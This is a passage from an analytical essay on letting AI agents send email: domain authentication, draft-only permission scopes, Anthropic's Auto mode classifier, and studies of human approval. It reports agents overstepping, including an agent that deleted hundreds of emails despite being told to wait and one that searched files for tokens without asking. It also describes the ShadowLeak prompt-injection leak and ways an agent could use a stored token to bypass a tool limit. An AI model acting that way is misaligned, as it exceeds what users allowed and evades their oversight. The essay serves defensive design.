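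    dmarc=pass header.from=example.com
From: Customer Care <care@example.com>
To: buyer@customer.example
Subject: Your spring discount
```

SPF passed for the service's own domain, which does not match the From address, but DKIM passed for example.com, which does, and one match is enough. The checks apply only to the domain, not to the part of the address before the @ sign, so the message passes even though the company has no mailbox called care@example.com and a reply from the customer would bounce.

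If the agent asked the service to put manager@example.com or the chief executive's address in the From field instead, the service would sign the message with the same key, and all three results would be the same. The service may have its own rule about which addresses an account can use, and a company should turn that rule on if it exists. But the customer's mail system can't check whether the service applied it.

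Exchange would have refused a similar request from a user who lacked permission for the address. The company's mail service makes this check, so it does not apply to a program that sends by another route. A credential for the sending service might therefore let the agent send mail as anyone in the company, which is much broader than Send As permission on one mailbox, although it cannot read any messages.

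Exchange has a narrower alternative for programs that send mail by SMTP, the standard email-sending protocol. Microsoft's *SMTP onboarding to App RBAC* (2025) announced that, from November 2025, administrators could give such a program a sending role limited to a chosen group of mailboxes. An agent with that role for only the sales mailboxes could not use it to send mail as the finance director.

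SPF can also be too permissive. If the company lists a source that lets others send under the company's domain, their messages may pass even though the company did not intend to allow them. Herr and Levine suggest marking such a source in the SPF record so that DMARC does not count its result. They add that the working group had "a lively discussion" about removing SPF from DMARC but did not reach consensus.

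### What a DMARC pass proves

A pass means the receiving system has confirmed that the domain's owner authorised its use. It does not show that the owner knew about this message, since the company may have published the key years earlier for another purpose. It also does not show that the manager wrote or approved the message, or that its contents are true. Herr and Levine warn of problems when systems treat a pass as a sign that a message is "in some way authentic".

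The distinction matters for agents that receive mail. Suppose the company's agent accepts emailed instructions only from the manager's address, and only if the message passes DMARC. This rule would block a stranger who forges her exact address and has no access to the company's sending systems, but not a colleague who can use the sending service or a second agent that has been misled into sending an instruction in her name. The agent needs another way to confirm that an instruction came from her, such as a request she must approve after signing in.

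A digital signature made with the manager's own key would be better evidence than a domain's signature, but it would still prove only that somebody used her key. If the agent works inside a mail program that signs everything automatically, its messages would carry her signature too.

DMARC's reports can help a company find out which services send under its name. Receiving systems may send the company regular summaries of the mail they have seen from its domain, including where it came from. Herr and Levine advise starting with a policy of "none" and reading these reports, because all but the simplest companies may have overlooked a server or an agreement with an outside sender. The reports could reveal an agent that one department had connected to a sending service, but not what the agent wrote in its messages.

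### The agent sends as the manager

In the sales manager's original arrangement, the agent replies from manager@example.com, with no Sender line naming the agent. The customer reads that the manager has confirmed his discount. He has no reason to ask whether she read his question, and every domain check on the message supports his belief that it came from her company.

A single wrong reply mainly results in the discount and an awkward conversation. Sending unwanted mail in volume damages the domain's reputation. If the agent sends 400 unwanted follow-up messages overnight and many recipients mark them as spam, their mail systems may start sending other mail from example.com to spam folders, including the finance department's invoices.

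An agent's mail is more likely to affect the reputation of its company's domain if it passes DMARC. Herr and Levine say that a receiving system can reliably associate mail that passes with the domain when it assesses reputation, whereas mail that fails should not count against the domain. The company can disown a forger's messages because they fail DMARC, but it can't disown its own agent's messages that way.

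### The agent sends on behalf of the manager

If the agent has its own account and the Send on Behalf permission, the customer may see "Sales Assistant on behalf of Sales Manager". He can then mention the second account if he complains, but he can't tell that the assistant is software, because a human assistant's messages would look the same. If his mail program hides the Sender field, he may not know that a second account was involved.

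The effect on reputation is the same as before, because the From address still belongs to example.com. The customer's reply goes to the manager's mailbox, so the agent can continue the conversation only if it has permission to read that mailbox. Having replies go to the manager may be an advantage if the company wants a person to handle everything after the first answer.

The arrangement can fail when an outside company runs the agent. Suppose the vendor's service sends the message with the manager in From and assistant@vendor.example in Sender, and signs it for vendor.example. DMARC compares the signature's domain with the domain in From, not Sender, so the message fails. If example.com's DMARC policy is to reject such messages, the customer may never receive it. To avoid this, the vendor has to send through the manager's mailbox or obtain a signing key for the company's domain, which would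 also let it write as anyone there. A Gmail alias for an address at another provider can have the same mismatch. Google's *REST Resource*, an undated developer reference, describes an optional setting that sends an alias's mail through a separate SMTP service, which could be the other domain's own.

### The agent sends from its own subdomain

The company could instead give the agent an address such as sales-assistant@agents.example.com. The customer sees that the message did not come from the manager's address but can still check that it came from the company's domain. Replies go to the agent's mailbox unless the message names a different reply address. If the agent sends too much mail, receiving systems can penalize agents.example.com and treat the finance department's invoices separately. This protects the invoices only partly, because each receiving system decides how far to separate the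 two.

Under relaxed alignment, a signature from a subdomain also matches a From address at the parent domain, a gap in the separation that a company could easily miss. If it gives the sending service a key only for agents.example.com, expecting the agent to be able to write only from that subdomain, the service could still send as manager@example.com and pass. Herr and Levine describe this danger for subdomains controlled by careless or malicious users, and they recommend strict alignment where it is a concern.

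The company has to request strict alignment in the record for example.com, because the receiving system applies the record that covers the From address. A strict rule on the subdomain alone would leave the manager's address unprotected. The rule must also cover both DKIM and SPF, since either one can produce a pass. This may disrupt a company with several existing services, because any service that sends from example.com but authenticates only with a subdomain would begin to fail the check. Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient, which suggests that few companies will have switched to strict alignment before adding an agent.

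The 2026 rules allow a more limited fix. The company can add the tag "psd=n" to the DMARC record for agents.example.com, which tells receiving systems to treat the subdomain as a separate organisation's domain. If those systems compare domains as Herr and Levine describe, the subdomain's signature should then no longer match example.com under relaxed alignment. The fix works only while the company controls the subdomain's DNS records, and it will not work with receiving systems that still identify an organisation's domain by the older method.

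Some customers, however, will find a separate address on an unfamiliar subdomain suspicious. They have good reason to be careful, because a fraudster could register a domain such as agents-example.com and pass DMARC for it. A company that wants customers to trust its agent's address should tell them about it in advance, perhaps on its website or in an email from the manager. For routine questions, I expect this to be less trouble than leaving customers to guess who wrote to them.

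### Telling the customer that an agent wrote the message

None of these addresses explicitly identifies the sender as software. "Sales Assistant" could be a person's job title, and "agents" could mean human sales agents. The company can also undo the benefit of a separate address by using the manager's name as the display name, because many phones show only that name. Whether the law requires disclosure depends on the country and on what the agent does, but a company that wants to disclose its use of an agent should do so in the message text.

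A company could ask the agent to add a line such as "An automated assistant wrote this reply." But the language model that writes the reply may leave the line out, either by mistake or because a stranger instructed it to. The disclosure is more reliable if the program that calls the model, or the company's mail server, adds the line after the model has finished.

A standard Gmail signature will not add a disclosure to the agent's replies. Google says that Gmail adds an alias's signature only to new emails composed in its web interface. The manager could put a disclosure in her signature settings and see it on every new message she types, while the replies the agent sends through the programming interface went out without it.

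## What a draft-only permission is and what enforces it

The sales manager could settle most of these questions about names and addresses by sending every reply herself. Under a draft-only permission, the agent can write a message but cannot send it. The agent's answer about the spring discount would wait in her Drafts folder until she opened it, perhaps removed the promise, and pressed "Send". The mail service would record an ordinary message from her own session, which would be accurate because she decided to send it.

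People say that an agent "can't" send mail when any of four different things is stopping it.

| Where the limit is | What stops the agent | What must fail before a message goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The mail service refuses to send for a token without that permission | The mail service's own check, unless somebody gives the agent a stronger token |
| Tool set | The agent's program offers the model no tool that sends | Somebody adds a sending tool, or a program uses the token without going through the tools |
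| Approval gate | The program holds each message until a person accepts it | The person accepts a bad message, or a setting lets it through without asking her |
| Instruction to the model | The model follows a sentence such as "don't send anything without asking me" | The model misreads, loses or disregards the sentence |

A limit set in the credential holds even if an attacker has complete control of the agent, because the mail service checks the credential on its own servers. The tool set and the approval gate usually depend on the program around the model. An instruction depends only on the model, which prompt injection targets. A company can find out which limit it has by asking what would block the call if the model tried to send a message now.

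### Gmail has no draft-only scope

Gmail has no scope that allows an agent to write drafts but not send them, so the credential cannot enforce a draft-only limit. In June 2026, Google described gmail.compose as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails". The broader gmail.modify also allows both, as does the scope for add-ons that act only while the user is working with them. Nylas, which sells email integrations, lists gmail.compose as an alternative to gmail.send for programs that need to send.

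Google also reviews the drafting scope more strictly than the sending scope. Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists gmail.compose but not gmail.send, which is classed as "sensitive", a lower tier. A developer who stores restricted data on a server, or transmits it, must also go through a security assessment. The ranking makes some sense, because gmail.compose gives access to the user's drafts as well as the power to send. An agent that answers mail also needs gmail.readonly, which is already restricted, so adding gmail.compose probably adds little to the review. Still, developers don't get an easier review if they want the agent only to draft mail and never send it.

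The practical way to use Gmail's credential to stop a reply-writing agent from sending email is to give up saved drafts too. With gmail.readonly alone, the agent can read the customer's question and show a proposed answer in its own window, and the manager can copy it into a reply. This is clumsy, and she has to fill in the recipients herself, but Gmail would reject any attempt to send with that token.

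### Microsoft separates drafting from sending

Microsoft Graph has a permission that covers drafts but not sending. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, an undated guide for administrators, describes Mail.ReadWrite as permission to create, read, update and delete email, but not to send it. Sending requires Mail.Send. The guide concerns programs that work without a signed-in user, which an administrator can limit to chosen mailboxes, but the same division applies when the manager signs in. An agent with only Mail.ReadWrite can save the discount reply as a draft, but Exchange rejects any attempt to send it.

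The draft-only limit holds only while nobody also grants Mail.Send. Microsoft offers a role, "Application Mail Full Access", that combines Mail.Send with the drafting permission, and an administrator in a hurry might choose it. The program can also get permissions from both Exchange roles and Entra, Microsoft's identity service, so the administrator has to check both. If she removes a sending role, the change can take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach the program.

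A hijacked agent with Mail.ReadWrite can do a good deal of harm without sending anything. It could delete the spring quotation, or change a figure in a draft that the manager wrote herself and is about to send. An agent that books meetings can also reach people outside the company, because it needs permission to write to the calendar, and everyone invited to a meeting receives the invitation's text. A company that withholds Mail.Send should therefore check what the agent can send through its other permissions.

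The table shows what each scope permits in a single mailbox.

| Scope | Draft | Send | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.send | No | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.compose | Yes | Yes | Drafts only | Drafts only |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by moving mail to the trash |
| mail.google.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, permanently |
| Graph Mail.Read | No | No | Yes | No |
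| Graph Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Graph Mail.Send | No | Yes | No | No |

Neither Gmail nor Microsoft has a scope that allows only drafting. Gmail's closest scope, gmail.compose, also lets the agent send the customer a promise, but not delete his messages. Microsoft's closest, Mail.ReadWrite, allows deletion but not sending. If the manager mainly fears what the agent might say in her name, Microsoft's scope suits her better.

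### Google's tool server for Gmail

Google instead limits sending through the tools it gives agents. Agents can use Gmail through a Model Context Protocol server run by Google, which listed nine tools for it in August 2026. The tools can search and read conversations, list and create drafts, and manage labels, but none can send email. In Google's example, a user asks for an email to a colleague, the agent calls create_draft, and the user reviews the draft and sends it from Gmail.

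The model fills in the recipients, including any blind copies, as well as the text. A manager who reviews only the text might send a copy to someone she didn't notice.

The same setup instructions tell developers to request the gmail.readonly and gmail.compose scopes. Because gmail.compose permits sending, the agent's program holds a token that permits it too, even though the server has no tool for sending. Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, as of September 2026, shows create_draft running on a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. The tool accepts any of three scopes, all of which permit sending. Google also has developers enable the ordinary Gmail API, the interface that other programs use, in the same project. If a program uses the token to call that API directly and send an email, the scope permits the request, so the server's lack of a sending tool doesn't prevent it.

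How much this matters depends on what else the agent can do. If the maker of a chat assistant keeps the tokens on its own servers, away from the model's tools, the model has no obvious route to them. But an agent that can run commands on the manager's laptop might find the token in a file and write a few lines of code to use it. It might do this to follow instructions in a stranger's email, or because the manager asked it to answer the customer and none of its tools could. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case with no attacker, in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking.

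By November 2026, Google required developers to mark an OAuth client as serving an AI agent before the client could call the tool servers for a signed-in user. Such a mark could let Google block agents' tokens from being used to send mail anywhere in Gmail. But Google presents it only as a condition for using the tool servers, and the two Gmail scopes had not changed.

The tools can also change. Google's *MCP Reference* explains how to request the server's current list, and it includes a tool for creating labels that was not among the nine in August. If Google added a sending tool, existing tokens would already have the scope for it.

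### Anthropic's Gmail connector in 2026

Anthropic's Gmail connector, which links a user's mailbox to its Claude assistant, went through such a change in 2026. It was read-only at first. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic still had a page, by then long out of date, stating that Claude "can't create, send, or modify" messages.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Gmail connector could write drafts. Fyxer, which sells a competing email assistant, reported that month that users had to send each draft themselves from Gmail. Fyxer also noticed that Google's consent screen already listed permission to send, although Anthropic had not switched the function on. The draft-only limit therefore came from the connector's tools, since users had already agreed to let it send email.

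Anthropic announced on 18 August that Claude could send emails in Gmail. The date comes from a copy of the company's X post at traeai (2026), and Android Authority (2026) reported the change the next morning. Users on paid plans could ask Claude to write and send a reply to a conversation. Schoon pointed out in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that users chose whether Claude had to ask before sending. By default, Claude had to ask.

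A manager who connected her mailbox in July had already seen Google's request for permission to send, so the new tools may not have required her to consent again. For Outlook users, the credential itself had prevented the connector from writing or sending mail. When Anthropic added tools for both to its Microsoft 365 connector on 7 July, an administrator had to consent to updated permissions before anyone could use them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

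On 29 October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still described approval as the default for every send, reply and forward. On company plans, the account's owners decided whether employees could turn off the approval prompt. By 27 November, Anthropic had revised the page to say that Claude asks by default "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, an automated check replaces the prompt, and a message can go out without the user seeing it unless the check flags it as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns on the same page that the check "can miss risky actions".

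In an update dated 22 October to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic said that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The manager might therefore change no settings, open a new session in November and find that Claude no longer asked before sending.

She can get the prompt back by switching to Manual mode, or by setting the sending tool to "Always ask" where that option exists. Settings with similar names may not work the same way. In *Claude*, a short guide to limiting connectors, Hartherz notes that a tool set to "Needs approval" runs without a prompt in Auto mode.

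A company can also return its agent to drafts only by blocking the tools that send email and leaving create_draft available. On 3 December, Anthropic's *Gmail* listed three sending tools, send_message, reply and forward, alongside create_draft and trash_message. Anthropic lets the owners of a company account block individual tools for everyone, and employees can't override the setting. The limit is in Anthropic's settings, though. Hartherz observes that the initial connection has full permissions whatever the user blocks afterwards, so Google would still accept a send request made with the same token.

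It is unclear who runs these tools. Powerdrill (2026), another vendor's blog, reports that Anthropic's directory marks the connector "Made by Google". If that is right, Google may be offering some clients tools for sending that its public list did not include in August. Anthropic says it does not control which tools developers make available and can't verify that the tools won't change.

### The automated check in place of the prompt

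An approval gate works if the person approving reads the message and understands what it commits her to. Auto mode assigns that review to a second call to a language model. Anthropic first released auto mode in March 2026 for Claude Code, its programming tool (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and has described that version in some detail.

1. When a tool returns text, a scanner looks for attempts to take over the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning before the agent reads the text.
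2. When the agent proposes an action that fixed rules don't already allow, a classifier reviews it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the tools' results, so that hostile text in them can't influence the decision.
3. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful. A slower pass then reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it finds harmless.
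4. If the classifier still refuses, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program turns to the user.

Suppose the check on Gmail works the same way, and the manager has told Claude to deal with routine customer questions. The classifier would receive her instruction and a reply confirming the discount, but not the customer's message or the spring quotation. It might well stop a reply that sent the company's price list to a stranger. But it would have no information that the discount ends in June, so it would have no basis for catching a mistake that the manager would notice immediately.

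Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it let 17% of them through. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The sample is small and all of it concerns programming, but this weakness is worrying for email, where one sentence from the manager may have to cover hundreds of replies.

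People do not necessarily do better. In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Many people would also find it easier to judge a reply to a customer than a line of code. The experiment is still decent evidence that a prompt offers little protection when people approve it without checking.

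Anthropic says that Auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who reads every request closely may lose protection by switching to it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that works in the user's browser, lists "messages sent as you" among the kinds of work that users should watch closely or consider approving step by step. That advice weighs against making Auto mode the default in an app that sends email.

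As of November 2026, Google's tool servers respond to some sensitive calls with a form on which a person must confirm the action, even when the call uses a grant that covers a whole organisation. The server withholds the action until then, so the check exists even if the agent's developer forgets to build one. But the form reaches the person through the agent's program, so the check still depends on that program to show the form and return the person's own answer.

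### Summer Yue's instruction to wait

Many users rely on an instruction alone because it takes one sentence to write and appears to work. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, relied on one in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a computer in her home. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reconstructs what happened from her posts.

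Yue had let the agent sort a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to look at her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

Yue said the cause was compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction. Yue is the only source for this explanation, and she was not sure it was complete. She had earlier deleted the lines in the agent's settings that told it to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

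The agent deleted mail rather than sending it, but an instruction not to send is also text in the model's context, alongside the emails, and the program can shorten or drop it. While the original instruction was in the context, the agent acted as though it had no permission to delete. Its credential had always allowed deletion, so nothing prevented it once the instruction was gone. She could not have discovered this during her weeks with the test inbox, because that inbox never filled the context.

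A read-only token or a tool set with no way to delete would have prevented the loss. A gate in the program around the model would at least have stopped the agent at the first message, because compaction changes what the model reads but doesn't affect the program's checks. Microsoft's draft-only credential, Mail.ReadWrite, would not have helped because it permits deletion.

Afterwards, the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to its memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then act. The rule may last longer there than it did in the conversation, but it is only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to delete her mail.

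## Why draft-only is used as a default, and the case against it

Google's tools for agents left the sending of Gmail messages to the user in August 2026, and Anthropic's connector did so until that month. When Anthropic lifted the limit, a user quoted in TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* worried that Claude would reveal his costs to his clients. Anyone who defends draft-only as the right default for email relies on five premises:

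1. A sent message usually cannot be recalled.
2. It speaks with the authority of the person it names and may commit her to something.
3. The agent can make mistakes, and text it reads can mislead it.
4. A person who reviews the drafts will catch enough of the bad ones.
5. The review costs less than the errors it prevents.

The premises about recall, authority and error establish only that unsupervised sending is risky. An opponent can accept them and still reject draft-only, because review is a poor remedy if it misses most errors or takes more time than preventing them is worth.

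### A sent message usually cannot be recalled

Once the customer's mail server has accepted a message, the standard email protocol gives the sender no way to take it back. Outlook's recall feature works only within the sender's own organisation. Gmail's "Undo Send" works by holding a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it.

A second email can often fix an agent's mistake, such as giving a customer the wrong meeting time. It can't make the recipient forget confidential information, though. Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho described such a case in November 2025. According to Business Today, a startup's founder emailed him to propose an acquisition and disclosed the price another company had offered. The founder's "browser AI agent" then sent a second email, which apologised for disclosing confidential information and added, "it was my fault as the AI agent".

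Vembu is the only source for this story, and he didn't name the founder or the company. He describes only two emails he received. The apology is weak evidence that the agent wrote the first email, because a language model can apologise for something it did not do. If the founder typed the price himself, a draft-only limit would not have kept it secret, but it would have stopped the agent from sending the apology, which revealed to a possible buyer that the figure was confidential and so probably real.

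### The message may commit the manager

The sales manager never meant to extend the spring discount, but the customer may still be able to hold her company to it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, covers this under apparent authority. Whatever the principal privately intended, someone has apparent authority to bind the principal when a third party reasonably believes that person has authority to act and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

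The company gave the sales manager her title and an email address at its domain. A customer who is offered a discount from that address has good reason to believe she is authorized to grant it. He would have less reason if the email offered 95% off, or if the company had told him that only signed quotations are binding.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so in law the software is probably not the manager's agent. The discount reply would be something like a letter she sent with a faulty machine. She might argue that she made a mistake, and the result would depend on the country and on what the customer did in relying on the promise. But she could not easily argue that someone else had written to the customer without her authority.

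If anything, draft-only strengthens the commitment an email makes, since a manager who opened the draft and pressed "Send" can hardly say afterwards that the promise wasn't hers. The value of draft-only depends on her reading the draft first. Many emails, such as "Thanks, we have your form", create no significant obligation.

### The agent can err or be misled

Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* lists the ways an email can go wrong: the model invents a fact, misunderstands the request, or follows an instruction hidden in an incoming message. Nobody seriously disputes that each can happen, but it is much harder to find out how often, and the most widely shared stories are a poor guide.

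In one such story from September 2026, which is unverified, a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their linked Gmail account without permission. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* reports that the original post is gone but screenshots remain, and the outlet could not confirm the claim. In one screenshot, the chatbot appears to admit that it looked up FBI contacts, wrote to them and received a "SENT" confirmation from Gmail. A copy in the Sent folder or an entry in Gmail's log would be far better evidence than the chatbot's account of its own conduct. Some readers dismissed the story on the ground that ChatGPT can only chat, which is a bad reason because assistants can now send email.

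Medicine has better data, because hospitals have used language models to draft replies to patients at scale. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined messages that patients sent to Stanford's clinics between October 2024 and January 2025, along with a model's draft replies. An automated check that could compare each draft with doctors' past replies found an error in 307 of 1,570 drafts, about 20%. A doctor who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary drafts, because the researchers had chosen half of the 100 from drafts that an automated check had already flagged.

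The 20% figure is also rough. The check matched the doctor's detailed labels on only half of the 100 messages, and newer models may do better. Not every error would hurt someone, since the categories include messages that are too short or lack empathy. Still, these were replies to real people, and a manager could reasonably assume that one draft in 50 contains a serious mistake.

### Whether a reviewer catches enough

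The argument for draft-only is weakest where it relies on human review to catch errors. A manager who reviews a draft sees what the agent wrote, but not necessarily what it read or left out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI system's outputs does not reliably catch its errors. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much people miss.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it is about to send contains the raw invoices, even though the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 55.0% of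 the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%. When the prompt also included the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, volunteers approved 32.5%.

A fourth group saw the same facts as the log, arranged so that one sentence stated what the action would do, and approved 24.2%. The difference between this display and the log could be chance, but the larger fall from 55.0% to 32.5% suggests that reviewers do better when they see more evidence. They also take longer, with a median decision time of 39 seconds for the log and 16 for the plain prompt.

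People without a software background did about as well in a preregistered study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those excess actions and spent 142 seconds on the whole simulated day, about eight seconds per action.

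The average covers a wide range. Only 21% of them let the assistant announce their travels in a public post, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of that 88% may have wanted the call made, so Yan's figure counts people who accepted a favour along with people who missed a problem. But an email agent's worst mistakes may well look like favours, since a helpful assistant would confirm the customer's discount promptly and politely.

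*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had 303 participants work on everyday tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. One of the nine scenarios used a mail agent in a working copy of a webmail program. Nobody had warned the participants to look for trouble, and only 8.6% noticed the attack. Because they were trying to finish a task rather than inspect a message, this figure is a lower bound on what a reviewer would catch, though it does describe a manager who approves her drafts while thinking about something else.

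| Study | What people did | Bad actions they stopped or noticed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Approved or refused an agent's actions | 45.0% | 16 seconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | Approved or refused an agent's actions | 75.8% | 33 seconds (median) |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervised a simulated day | 59.6% | About 8 seconds (mean) |
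| Anthropic's paid testers | Approved or refused programming commands | 13.6% | Not given |
| Li and colleagues | Worked alongside a compromised agent | 8.6% | Not applicable |

None of these people were reviewing replies to their own customers, and someone who is could do better or worse than they did. A sales manager knows that the discount ends in June, which no volunteer could know about an invented company, and she has to live with the result. But half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers saw an unsafe one about every minute. A manager whose agent is right 49 times out of 50 has much less reason to stay alert.

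A reviewer's confidence doesn't show how well the review went. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. A new display tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their answers, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The manager's sense that she reads her drafts carefully is therefore weak evidence that she does. She could test it by having a colleague put a wrong price in a few of them.

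### The 93% approval figure

Critics of human review often cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) use it in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* to support the fair point that giving an agent narrow permissions and having it frequently request more shifts the burden onto users, who then tend to approve whatever lets the work continue.

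The 93% figure comes from Anthropic's engineering post of 25 March 2026 on Claude Code's auto mode, which says of permission prompts that "in practice users accept 93% of them anyway". The post doesn't state the period, the number of users or prompts, or the counting method. In August, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%, also without describing the sample.

Neither figure shows that people approve carelessly, because a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose three requests in every 100 are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those three and approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses three requests at random also approves 97%, but stops on average only 3% of the bad ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were bad, and the usual way to know is to plant bad requests.

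Anthropic planted commands in an experiment with paid testers, and the result is much stronger evidence than the 97% figure. The testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop is a direct measure of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests.

Other evidence suggests why attention declines. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information to judge the action.

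People may review an email draft more carefully than a permission prompt. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They can read a plan and form an opinion about it, as they can with a reply to a customer. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read what they are able to judge.

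### Drafts pile up

An agent that works overnight can leave a manager 40 drafts to read in the morning. Customers wait until she has read them, so she loses the quick replies that made the agent attractive, and she may not save much time either.

New York University's study of AI drafts, the most detailed on this point, covered more than 55,000 patient messages over ten months, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The 75 health workers in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, and those extra drafts gave the workers more to look at. Using a draft cut response time by about 7%, or 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save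 7% on response times*.

Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, comparing AI replies with the doctors' real ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that use of drafts is low in real clinics, nearly all drafts need editing before they are sent, and time savings are inconsistent.

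These results are weaker evidence against draft-only than they first appear. If doctors have to edit nearly every draft, an agent that sent the drafts unread would send many poor messages. Unwanted drafts are a separate problem, which a better agent could avoid by not drafting replies to messages that need none. The objection to draft-only is strongest where the drafts are already good, because review is then the only thing slowing the mail down.

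### ShadowLeak and other routes out of the mailbox

A draft-only limit covers only one of the ways information can leave a mailbox. In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could search a connected Gmail account and browse the web. An email with hidden instructions could cause the agent to pass personal information from the mailbox to an outside server through a web request. The agent sent no email, so there was no draft for anyone to review. The request also came from OpenAI's servers, so security tools on a company's network could not detect it.

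Radware reported the flaw privately, and OpenAI fixed it before the details became public. The fix closed that route, but any agent that reads strangers' mail and can make web requests still has the combination of abilities the attack used. A manager who checks only her Drafts folder for disclosures will miss anything the agent disclosed elsewhere.

This objection refutes the claim that draft-only keeps a mailbox confidential, which careful defenders don't make. It doesn't affect the case for using draft-only to prevent unwanted promises, since a promise can do harm only if it reaches the customer. A company that worries about leaks should also restrict the agent's web access.

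### Looser arrangements

The strongest argument against draft-only is that, if most replies are harmless and reviewers tire, checking every acknowledgement wastes attention the sales manager will need later to check a price. Under tiered approval, the agent sends some kinds of message itself and leaves the rest as drafts. The manager might let it confirm that a form has arrived but require approval for any message that mentions money, dates or contract terms.

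If the agent's own model decides which messages need approval, it can be misled into classifying a promise as routine. Fixed templates are safer. If the agent can choose only among ten approved sentences, and a program blocks any other message that hasn't been approved, the worst the agent can do alone is choose the wrong sentence.

Users may also fail to commit to a rule. In Yan's study, another group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then approved 67% of the excess actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The two groups weren't deciding about quite the same actions, so the comparison is only rough. Even so, an "ask" rule offers protection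 only if the user refuses the actions she should refuse.

Yan suggests a narrower rule, under which the agent can write to a recipient without approval once the user has repeatedly approved messages to that recipient, while messages to new people still need approval. This deals well with a stranger who tricks the agent into sending him the price list. It doesn't stop the agent from wrongly promising the customer a discount, because the customer is a known recipient. The auditor in Hossain and colleagues' example was also an approved recipient.

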